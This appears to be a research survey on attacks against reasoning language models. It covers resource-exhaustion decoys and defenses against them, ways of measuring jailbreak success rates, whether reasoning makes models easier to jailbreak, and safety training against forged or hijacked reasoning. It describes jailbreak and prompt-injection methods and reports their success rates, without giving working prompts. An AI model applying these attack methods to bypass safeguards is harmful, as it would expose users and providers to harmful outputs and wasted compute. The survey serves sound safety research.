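A cap on reasoning tokens is the simplest defense and limits the cost of each response, but it is hard to choose the right cap. A cap of 8,000 tokens would reduce the cost of the Sudoku decoy from $0.21 to $0.08, still eight times the normal cost in the example above. It would also cut off the model's reasoning on many olympiad problems, which took 8,923 tokens on average. The cap in Liu and colleagues' simulation was four times as high, and malicious requests still took most of the computing time.

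How much a cap harms honest users depends on their questions. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that 256 tokens were enough for routine mathematics but found no sufficient budget for the harder AIME problems. Some of those attempts were stuck in loops and more tokens did not help, so a cap would not have harmed those users. Other attempts recover late. *CALM* (2026) tested methods that stop a model once it seems to have settled on an answer, and found that they often turned a correct answer into a wrong one by stopping the model before it corrected itself.

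Agents also need a cap on the whole task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that spreads the extra work over many calls to outside tools, so each step stays within its limit and the task still succeeds.

Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning in advance, based only on the user's question, because an attacker cannot alter the question. A user who asks a short question about a difficult document would then get too little reasoning.

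Ordinary safety filters do little against decoys, because a decoy such as a Sudoku is not harmful. None of the three filters that Kumar and colleagues tested flagged the attack. As a defense, they also had GPT-4o either remove irrelevant material from the source or paraphrase it before the reasoning model read it. Without an attack or a defense, the model used 540 reasoning tokens and answered 60% of the questions correctly.

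| Defense | Type of decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | General-purpose | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Written for the document | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General-purpose | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Written for the document | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed completely against the general-purpose decoy. The filter apparently kept the puzzle, which is presented as essential, and discarded the text that the model needed. It did remove decoys written for the document, but it also removed useful information. (The paper's text gives the accuracy in that case as 40%, not 30%.) Paraphrasing worked better, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test used very few questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both defenses probably reduce accuracy most on hard questions, because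 those are more likely to depend on exact wording or on a detail that looks irrelevant.

Caching stores an answer and reuses it when someone asks the same question. If many users ask the same thing about a poisoned page, the model has to solve the decoy only once. Caching should do little against ReasoningBomb, because Liu and colleagues rewarded their prompt-writing model for writing varied prompts. A service could also reuse answers for similar questions, but a small change to a hard question can change its answer completely.

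Live monitoring is meant to stop reasoning only when it goes wrong. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to check each reasoning step as it was written and halt the process at the first fault. Under OverThink, this cut the average output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 939 tokens to 273. Under Deadlock, an attack that traps a model in repetition, output fell from 8,192 tokens to 52.

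Halting the model saves money but leaves the user without an answer, so an attack that would have raised the provider's costs disrupts the service instead. The monitor also stopped 2.07% of sound reasoning traces in one test and 5.75% in another. Hard questions are probably interrupted wrongly more often, since their longer traces give the monitor more chances to make a mistake.

The monitor needs computing power too. It receives the whole trace so far at every step, so for a trace of 100 steps with 100 tokens each, it reads a total of

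100 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 505,000 tokens

to check 10,000, although software can reuse some of that work. The extra delay was small in the researchers' tests because the monitor runs alongside the model. It also has to see the raw trace, so a company that builds on a model with hidden reasoning cannot use it and has to rely on the provider.

A provider can instead monitor the model's attention as it reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, trained a classifier to distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and endless loops, based on how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own text. When the classifier detects either problem, the software shifts the attention back toward a normal pattern and lets the model continue, so a user with a hard question may still get an answer. Across five models, this modestly lowered the share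 of responses stuck in loops, by an average of 9.8 percentage points, and largely preserved performance on ordinary questions.

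## How is attack success measured?

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which text researchers score, what they count as harmful, who judges, how many attempts they allow and what they divide by. Changing one of these choices can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same attack and model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if those probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its probability accurately. Their example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would not make that comparison fair, and they argue that comparisons of jailbreaks often have the same flaw.

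### What counts as a success

Chen and colleagues judge only the final answer, so they count a model as safe if it plans a crime in its reasoning and then refuses. Struppek and colleagues also judge the reasoning trace, so they would count the same model as jailbroken. If the attacker has prefilled part of the answer, the judge should ignore that part. Brůna and colleagues removed it before scoring.

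Only full hits counted as successes. Counting partial hits too would have raised the attack success rate (ASR) for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a fixed answer opening from 19% to 41%.

A yes-or-no count also doesn't show how harmful the answers were, as Kuo and colleagues found when they rated the harmfulness of answers to H-CoT and SelfCipher from 0 to 5. Success counts and harm ratings can rank attacks differently. Against Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues' forged plans succeeded more often than their reworded requests (38% versus 29%) but had a lower average harm score (13.9 versus 16.7 out of 100).

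### Four judges, one set of answers

Chen and colleagues computed attack success rate (ASR) in four ways and usually reported the average. The table shows all four rates for two attacks on gpt-oss-20b with HarmBench requests.

| Rule for success | AutoRAN | Forged plan |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains no stock refusal phrase | 67.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, calls it unsafe | 13.3% | 91.5% |
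| HarmBench's classifier finds the requested behavior | 1.8% | 83.5% |
| StrongREJECT's judge scores it above 10 out of 100 | 66.0% | 96.8% |
| Average | 37.1% | 92.4% |

One rule counts any response that isn't a recognizable refusal as a success, even a harmless lecture. HarmBench's classifier counts only clear instances of the requested behavior. AutoRAN's educational pretexts tend to produce indirect answers, which are successes under the first rule but not under HarmBench's. AutoRAN's success rate averaged 37% across judges, but it was not close to 37% under any one of them.

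A common measure of agreement between judges is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the judges agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. On StrongREJECT requests, kappa for the four judges was 0.80 for the forged verdict but 0.30 for AutoRAN. All four judges agreed that 0.6% of AutoRAN's answers were harmful and 57.8% were safe, and they disagreed about the remaining 41.6%.

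Kappa also helps to interpret the 92% agreement between Brůna and colleagues' judge and one of the researchers. In the condition checked, the judge labelled 65% of responses hits, 3% partial hits and 32% misses. If the researcher used the labels in the same proportions, chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, so kappa is about 0.83. That is good agreement, but the check covered only one model under one attack. If a model refuses nearly everything, a judge that labelled every response a miss would agree with people almost every time.

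Another option is a panel of judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* uses five, each from a different company, and counts an attempt as successful if at least four label it harmful. Across 6,840 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20% harmful, while the other four judges ranged from 58% to 67%. Because Gemini usually did not label an attempt harmful, success often required all four of the others to do so.

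Opus 4.8 looked like the weakest Claude model if the threshold was one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 did if it was three or more. The panel judged only attempts that a first scoring model had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes that the first model had missed.

### Do the judges agree with people?

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an encouraging early test of jailbreak judges on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. Three expert annotators reached 95% agreement, GPT-4 scored 88%, and several open-source judges scored about 80%.

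*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed much worse on responses produced by attacks. It ran five attack methods on four open-weight models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on average.

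This does not mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use, because the sample left out every response that the first judge had labeled safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. But errors among flagged responses matter most, because those are the responses reported as an attack's successes.

The researchers propose a correction:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

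Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirm. If a judge marks 80% of attack attempts as successful and people confirm half of those verdicts, the corrected success rate is 40%. This correction removes false positives but does not add successes the judge missed. Precision also varies by attack and model, so precision measured on one attack cannot safely be used to correct the success rate of another.

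Human labels also have limits. In this study, annotators judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could label a useless answer as harmful.

Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between StrongREJECT's scores and those of five annotators. This does not necessarily contradict the near-chance result, because they compared averages for eight conditions, using 40 sampled responses, and a judge can rank whole attacks much as people do while misjudging many individual answers. StrongREJECT also gave AutoRAN a higher average score than the annotators did, 35 against 26 out of 100.

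Newer judges can still produce very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, the ASRs from two recent judges differed by about 30 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

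If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A paper that allows ten attempts can therefore report about eight times the success rate of a paper that allows one, for the same attack on the same model.

The calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. If difficulty varies, a single-attempt average is not enough to predict the result of many attempts. Suppose half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average per attempt is still 5%, but ten attempts break about 33% of requests. If 5% of requests always succeed and the others never do, more attempts gain nothing.

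Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates two kinds of repetition. An attacker can make N random variations of a request and sample M answers to each. The success rate is the average over requests of

1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N

where p is the chance that one answer to a particular variation is harmful. Sampling again helps little if the variation is a bad one, whereas a new variation brings a new value of p. Biroli fitted a model of these probabilities to results from up to 100 variations and used it to predict success at 10,000. The tests covered open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The model does not describe attacks that learn from each refusal.

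Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts would produce at least one false success on about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this attack benefited disproportionately from false positives, and recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of relying on one.

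The denominator of a success rate also needs a careful definition, because "attempt" can mean two things in the same study. In the tests of Claude models, Franco counted a whole search, in which a program tries and refines many prompts, as one attempt, but counted each prompt as an attempt when the disguise was fixed.

### Two papers, one model

*Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) and Zhao and colleagues' study of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking tested the same attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with HarmBench requests. *Capability-Routed Guard* tested a defense and first measured the attacks without it.

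| Attack | Zhao and colleagues | Liu, Wu and Sakuma |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 99% | 100% |
| AutoRAN | 69% | 57% |
| Mousetrap | 44% | 78% |

They agree about the strongest attack but reverse the order of the other two. A judge that was simply more lenient would have raised both rates, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Several other differences could contribute:

- **Requests.** Zhao and colleagues used a fixed set of 100. Liu, Wu and Sakuma do not state how many they used.
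- **Judge.** Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu, Wu and Sakuma used a language model that they do not name. AutoRAN's rate is especially sensitive to this choice, as Chen and colleagues' four rules show.
- **Counting rule.** Mousetrap's designers required three successes in three attempts. If each attempt works 76% of the time, independently, all three work only 44% of the time. Both papers say that they followed the original methods, but a different reading of this one rule could produce most of the gap.
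- **Reconstruction.** Researchers who rerun an attack may use different helper models or prompts. Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of H-CoT's prompt-writing step because the original team had not released the code.
- **Model and settings.** Google may have changed the model or its filters between the tests. The teams may also have used different limits on output length or different sampling settings.
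- **Chance.** Each rate comes from a limited number of requests.

The researchers' incentives could also have affected the results. A new attack looks better if rival attacks do poorly, and a defense looks better if attacks are strong without it. Neither paper contains evidence of such an effect.

Chance is the easiest of these explanations to test. A common 95% interval for a success rate p̂ from n requests, the Wilson interval, is

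[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 94 successes in 100, it runs from about 87% to 97%. Even 100 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 96%. The difference between Zhao and colleagues' 94% on o4-mini and 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore be chance.

If both papers used 100 requests, the 12-point gap for AutoRAN has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it too could be due to chance. The 34-point gap for Mousetrap is far too large to be due to chance. These margins reflect only random variation in which requests were sampled, not bias in the judge, which testing more requests would not fix.

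### Complications with reasoning models

Researchers can score the full reasoning trace of an open-weight model, but often only the final answer of a commercial one, because its trace is hidden or summarized. Counting harmful traces only for the open-weight model would make it look worse even if the two models behaved identically.

Length limits can make a model look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues limited closed models to 1,000 generated tokens per response. If the reasoning counts toward such a limit, a model may run out of tokens before it answers, and a judge would then find nothing harmful.

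Missing answers cause a similar problem. Brůna and colleagues reported 99% success in one condition with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, based on 97 usable responses. Counting the three missing responses as failures would lower the rate to 96%. The effect was much larger in Franco's tests, where Fable 5 returned text for only 56% of attempts. The search attack succeeded in 5.0% of all attempts, which is the rate an attacker would see, but in 9.7% of those the model answered.

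Encoded answers can also cause a judge to miss successful attacks. The instructions for HarmBench's classifier require an answer to be in English or otherwise easy for English speakers to recognize as harmful, so harmful text in a cipher would fail that test unless the researchers decoded it first. Judging only the first lines of an answer can miss harmful material that comes later. Franco read a sample of responses that all five judges had called harmful and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing before supplying the harmful material.

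An empty or blocked response may come from the provider's filter rather than the model. Liu, Wu and Sakuma count a harmless prompt as wrongly refused whether their defense, the model or the provider's filter stopped it. This is a reasonable way to measure what users experience, but it doesn't show which part refused. With harmful requests, mistaking the filter's blocks for the model's refusals can make the model's safety training look better than it is.

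Providers can update a model without changing its name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models partly for this reason and partly because harmful requests often led to suspended accounts. A suspension partway through a test can leave a biased sample.

### What a trustworthy report should state

Most of these problems are manageable if researchers publish enough detail for others to see what they counted:

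- The exact model version, the test dates, whether they used a website or an API, the reasoning effort, the output limit and the filter settings.
- The source of the requests, how the researchers selected them, and the success rate on the same requests without an attack.
- Whether the judge read the trace or only the answer, the written rule for harm, and a harm rating alongside the success count.
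- The judge's name and version, with its false alarms and misses on a sample of responses that people have read in full. *SoK* adds the judge's consistency and its cost in tokens.
- The success rate after one attempt and at the maximum number allowed, with a definition of "attempt".
- The numbers of successes, attempts and distinct requests, with an uncertainty interval, and separate counts for empty responses, errors and filter blocks.

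Researchers should also keep the individual verdicts. Franco kept them, and could therefore recalculate every rate at a stricter or looser threshold without rerunning the judges.

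## Are reasoning models easier to jailbreak than other models?

Turning reasoning on makes some models much easier to jailbreak and others much harder, even with the same prompts and the same judge. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly is less informative, because the two usually also differ in size, safety training or release date.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

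Some models can work either way. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), a study of models that also read images, describes them as a single set of parameters with two modes. The user chooses whether the model writes a reasoning trace before its answer. Researchers can attack both modes with the same prompts and calculate

effect of reasoning = ASR with reasoning on − ASR with reasoning off

A positive result means that reasoning made the model easier to jailbreak. The model's size and release date cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both modes.

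The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026), from the developers of a Korean open-weight model, has the widest comparison of this kind from 2026. The developers tested four models on 224 Korean prompts from their staff and from an in-house event where people tried to make models misbehave. Of these prompts, 78% were conversations that worked toward a harmful goal over several messages. GPT-5 judged the responses.

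| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% | +21.8 points |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.9% | 21.0% | −0.9 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% | −25.5 points |

With 224 prompts, the margin of error for each difference is at most about 9 percentage points. Chance could explain the results for A.X K1 and Qwen3.5 but not those for A.X K2 and GLM-5.1. The developers counted missing responses as successful attacks, which could make reasoning look less safe if long traces sometimes reached the output limit. However, they report that few responses were missing.

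*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggested that studies disagree about the effect of reasoning because they use different attacks. Those that find reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak often use attacks designed for reasoning models, while those that find it makes them harder to jailbreak use general attacks. This cannot explain the Korean results, since all four models were tested with the same general attacks.

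The developers of A.X K2 think the outcome depends on how a model's safety behavior is divided between its reasoning trace and its answer. One possible cause of the gap is that, in the main stage of fine-tuning, safety material made up roughly 0.5% of the text without reasoning but only about 0.1% of the text with reasoning. They did not test this explanation.

Studies of the small Qwen3 models agree more closely. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent mostly plain harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The increase at 8 billion could be due to chance. When the researchers also counted harmful material in the reasoning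 trace, the increases were larger, at 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. But that measure favors the mode without reasoning, which has no trace to judge.

*Safe2Harm* (2025) tried six attack methods on three sizes of Qwen3 and found that most succeeded more often with reasoning on. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B responded safely 52.0% of the time with reasoning and 75.6% without it. Both results come from one family of models, so they are weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Qwen3.5, a later generation, showed no such effect in the Korean test.

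Reasoning may make little difference when an attacker can try many wordings. Latif and colleagues also reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and recorded the most effective style for each model. On the Qwen3 models, that style succeeded on 97.9% to 99.1% of requests with reasoning on and 92.6% to 95.3% with reasoning off.

Comparing a two-mode model with reasoning on and off shows the effect of turning reasoning on, but not whether the model would have been safer if its developers had never taught it to reason. Developers train the same parameters for both modes, so switching reasoning off does not turn the model into an ordinary chat model.

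### Three pairs of models

In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (June 2025), Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin compared separate models instead. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used garak, a tool for testing the security of language models, to run 35 probes, each a set of attack prompts. The average ASR was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others.

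| Category | Probes | Models that answer directly | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play as a model without rules | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Automated tree search | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |

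In cross-site scripting, the attacker gets the model to write code that runs in another person's browser and can steal data. Tree search is an automated attack that writes many versions of a prompt and builds on the promising ones. An adversarial suffix is text added to the end of a request.

The overall average depends heavily on how many probes each category has. Nearly half of the probes are versions of the same role-play, while only one uses tree search. If each category has equal weight, the averages become 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others, which reverses the order. Neither weighting reflects how often real attackers use each method, so neither average establishes which group is easier to jailbreak.

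Of the categories, only role-play, tree search and suffixes are jailbreaks in the usual sense, and the reasoning models did worse on average in all three. They did better on cross-site scripting, prompt injection and plain requests for malware. These are also security problems, but they don't test whether a disguised request gets past a model's refusals.

The evidence on the two largest differences is thin. Tree search and suffixes had one probe each, and the tree-search rates are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each was calculated from only 27 judged responses. The pairs also gave conflicting results.

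| Attack | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Qwen2.5-Coder → QwQ | Llama-3.3 → Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tree search | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |
| Adversarial suffix | 0% → 47.4% | 0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0% |

Reasoning training therefore does not always make a model vulnerable to these attacks. The pairs are also imperfect matches. The Qwen pair compares a general reasoning model with a coding specialist. The two Llama models differ in size, and different companies carried out their final training. The DeepSeek models are the closest match because they have the same size and architecture, but R1 went through its own safety stage.

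### Which attacks does more reasoning stop?

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training either model against the attacks. In many tests, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned more.

The clearest results came from artificial tasks with an exact rule for what the model should do, which made failures easy to recognize. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked block of text. The attacker filled the block with examples or arguments meant to make the model answer 42. In another, a web page told the model to output a certain word instead of answering the user's question.

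Two tests were closer to ordinary jailbreaking. In the first, the researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. These scores improved almost steadily as reasoning increased. In the second, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average covers only 20 successful prompts, so the doubling is only slightly more than chance might produce. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

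More reasoning did not help against every attack. A program that could reword a harmful request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few attempts, whatever the level of reasoning. It often removed the sign of bad intent and asked for general information that also has legitimate uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to a mismatch between the judge, which still compared the answer with the original harmful request, and the model's policy, which may have allowed the answer. Attacks that optimize the model's internal representation of the prompt also remained effective when the attacker controlled enough of it, although ordinary users don't have that access. The researchers also found attacks that cut the reasoning short and cases where the model got stuck in unproductive reasoning.

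They list four requirements for a safe response: the model must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, a clear policy must exist, the model must know that policy, and it must be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their results show that extra reasoning helps only with the last, which explains many of the exceptions. Forged reasoning interferes with the first requirement because the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own. Other requests exploit gaps in the policy, where the second requirement isn't met.

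o1's training to reason about a safety policy also matters, because other models may use the extra reasoning for something else. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that turning reasoning on made prompt injection more successful against Qwen-Flash in seven of eight tests. In a banking task, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected instructions without making it better at spotting them. OpenAI's injected instruction only asked for one word, so reasoning could do little to help its models carry it out. In the test of GPT-5-mini with Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, changing the reasoning effort made no clear difference.

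### Do robust models gain the most?

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why extra computation protects some models and not others. Its Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis is that computation at the time of answering helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model cannot apply a rule to an input it doesn't understand, however long it reasons.

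They tested the hypothesis with images. An attacking program slightly changed a picture's pixels, step by step, until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a ball a cube. The prompt could include a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust that description over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times to add computation. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed on three versions of the model LLaVA.

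| Training on altered images | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extensively trained version gained the most in both absolute and relative terms. When the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes, which kept the pictures closer to ordinary ones, the lightly trained version also gained clearly, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

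The researchers also had the models reason step by step about 200 altered pictures, because repeating a sentence is not reasoning. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points in the version without special training, and by 9.5 and 11 points in the other two. Only the two larger gains were statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of a difference between the versions than it seems, because their gains are at most 4.5 points apart. A better test used a model trained to write long reasoning traces. Longer reasoning made it significantly more robust only after the researchers retrained the part that processes images.

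None of these experiments involved a text jailbreak. For text, the hypothesis would predict that reasoning protects a model best against the kinds of attack that appeared in its training. Results from the cipher attack SEAL fit that prediction, since reasoning seemed to help Claude 3.7 Sonnet only when the attack used a single cipher. However, better decoding explains these results equally well.

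### Fewer harmful answers, but more detailed ones

ASR may also miss part of the effect of reasoning. Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes a harmful answer less likely but more detailed. In their theory, the expected harm of a response to a jailbreak is

H = V × D

V is the share of the material the model will write that people would consider harmful. D is the average harm of that material, which increases with its detail. With each step of reasoning, the model checks what it is about to write again and identifies more of it as dangerous, so V falls. It also works out more specifics, so D rises. If V falls from 0.10 to 0.06 while D doubles from 1 to 2, the expected harm, V × D, rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

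The proof that V falls depends on strong assumptions. One is that a step of reasoning can change the model's verdict from safe to dangerous but never the reverse. Another is that reasoning removes harmful material faster than harmless material. A model that reasons its way into helping violates the first assumption, and forged reasoning is meant to change the verdict from dangerous to safe. The theory therefore describes what happens when a model reasons soundly about safety, but it cannot predict when a model will do so.

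Reasoning also doesn't always help a model recognize an attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used Gemini, Claude and GPT models as attack detectors. All of them did better without reasoning, some slightly and others clearly, although the study allowed only a small amount of reasoning.

Lu and colleagues' tests support the first half of their theory. Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step lowered the share of FicDetail prompts that they answered. The tests compared each model with itself, so a difference in safety training cannot explain the drop.

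The evidence about detail is mixed. Judges compared answers from each reasoning model and its counterpart, and chose the more harmful and specific one. Counting a draw as half a win, human judges favored o1's answers over GPT-4o's about 63% of the time, but QwQ's over Qwen2.5's only about 51% of the time. When answers were scored individually, however, the reasoning models had lower average harmfulness in all three pairs. On a scale from 1 to 5, o1 averaged 4.57 and GPT-4o averaged 4.75. Whether reasoning increases the total harm therefore depends on the measure.

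### Reasoning or better safety training?

Developers often change a model's safety training when they add reasoning. The OLMo 3 models make it easier to separate the effects of these changes, because their developers released versions from several stages of training. Latif and colleagues tested 12 versions with 7 billion parameters, all from the same base model. The figures below are the shares of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

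| Version | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% |
| Chat model, after imitating examples | 3.0% |
| Reasoning model, after imitating examples | 8.9% |
| Chat model, final | 3.9% |
| Reasoning model, final | 7.6% |

The reasoning model was less safe than the chat model, but this gap already existed after the first stage of training, in which the models learn to imitate examples. The gap had narrowed by the end of training, so the later reinforcement learning did not create it. The two models also learned from different examples, which could explain the gap even if reasoning had no effect.

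The other OLMo versions show that the choice of training can greatly affect how often a model gives unsafe answers. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different data and goals. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 10.3% in the version trained to follow instructions to 55.7% in the one trained on general tasks. Training on mathematics, the standard way to teach reasoning, gave 35.1%, close to the base model's rate. These differences are far larger than the gap between the final chat and reasoning models.

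The attack success rate fell by 47.3 percentage points from A.X K1 to the newer A.X K2 with reasoning off, but by only 31.3 points with reasoning on. A.X K2 was also larger and had different pre-training, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to safety training.

Robustness can change even between two releases of the same model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5, and 8.19% on Fable 5's next minor release. Whether Fable 5 appears safer than Opus 4.8 therefore depends on which Fable 5 release is tested.

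Individual models also differ too much for the label "reasoning model" to predict their safety. In another of Latif and colleagues' tests, two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. On one benchmark, VibeThinker-3B, also a reasoning model, had a lower unsafe-answer rate than the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (18.3% against 21.8%). But VibeThinker-3B produced an answer only 63.8% of the time there, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it refused more requests.

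### When the attacker can choose the mode

If users can switch reasoning on and off, an attacker can choose the mode that is easier to jailbreak, so the relevant success rate is at least the rate for that mode. In the Korean test, that rate is 66.1% for GLM-5.1, because the attacker can remove the protection that reasoning provides by turning it off. For A.X K2, it is 33.9%, with reasoning on.

An attacker who tries both modes may succeed more often than with either one alone, because some prompts may work in only one mode. Qwen3.5 had almost the same success rate in each mode, 21.9% and 21.0%. Trying both would raise the rate to 42.9% if entirely different prompts succeeded in each mode, but would not help if the same prompts succeeded in both. The published totals do not show how many prompts succeeded in both modes.

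Attackers who can read or write in a model's reasoning trace can also attack the model in ways that would not work on a model without one. H-CoT, however, needs only a prompt and works on models with or without a trace.

A company that hosts a two-mode model can keep it in the safer mode for all users, although reasoning is slower and costs more. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch the model to the less safe mode.

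## Can training make reasoning resist hijacking?

Training can make small open-weight models much better at recovering from reasoning that has gone wrong. However, the lowest ASR on H-CoT prompts left out of training was still about 60%. Researchers have tested recovery training mainly on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and mostly against fixed attacks.

### Safe from the first token

The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on examples of safe reasoning. For a request x and a safe reasoning trace z, this supervised training reduces

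loss = −Σ log p(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_(t−1))

The model learns to predict each token z_t after a safe beginning. If no training example starts unsafely and then recovers, the loss does not depend on what the model does after an unsafe start. An attacker who forges reasoning puts the model in that unfamiliar state, where it can continue the unsafe reasoning rather than correct it.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers tended to become safer or less safe depending on the reasoning they were given to continue. They took the first 200 words of the reasoning that DeepSeek's smallest distilled R1 model wrote about each StrongREJECT request and had other models continue it. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When the smallest model continued the larger model's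 reasoning instead, its share rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. Qwen3-4B, which was 95.2% safe on its own, became less safe with either model's reasoning.

Researchers often use two sets of safe traces for comparison. *SafeChain* (2025) has 40,000 examples. *STAR-1* (2025) has only 1,000 and follows the idea of deliberative alignment. To build it, Wang, Tu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 about 41,000 harmful requests, each with the relevant safety policy, and had it write a trace and an answer for each. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and they cut these to 1,000 while keeping a variety of topics and sources.

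The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. ASR here is the share of harmful requests that did not get a safe answer.

| Training data | ASR, average of four tests | ASR, WildJailbreak | Reasoning accuracy, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.6% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 32.9% | 36.4% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 29.4% | 30.8% | 59.7% |
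| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 6.7% | 12.4% | 57.4% |

Choosing training examples carefully helped more than adding more of them. Including reasoning traces also helped, since the same model trained on STAR-1's answers alone still had an average attack success rate of 20.8%. Ordinary chat models, however, did better when trained on answers alone than on answers with traces.

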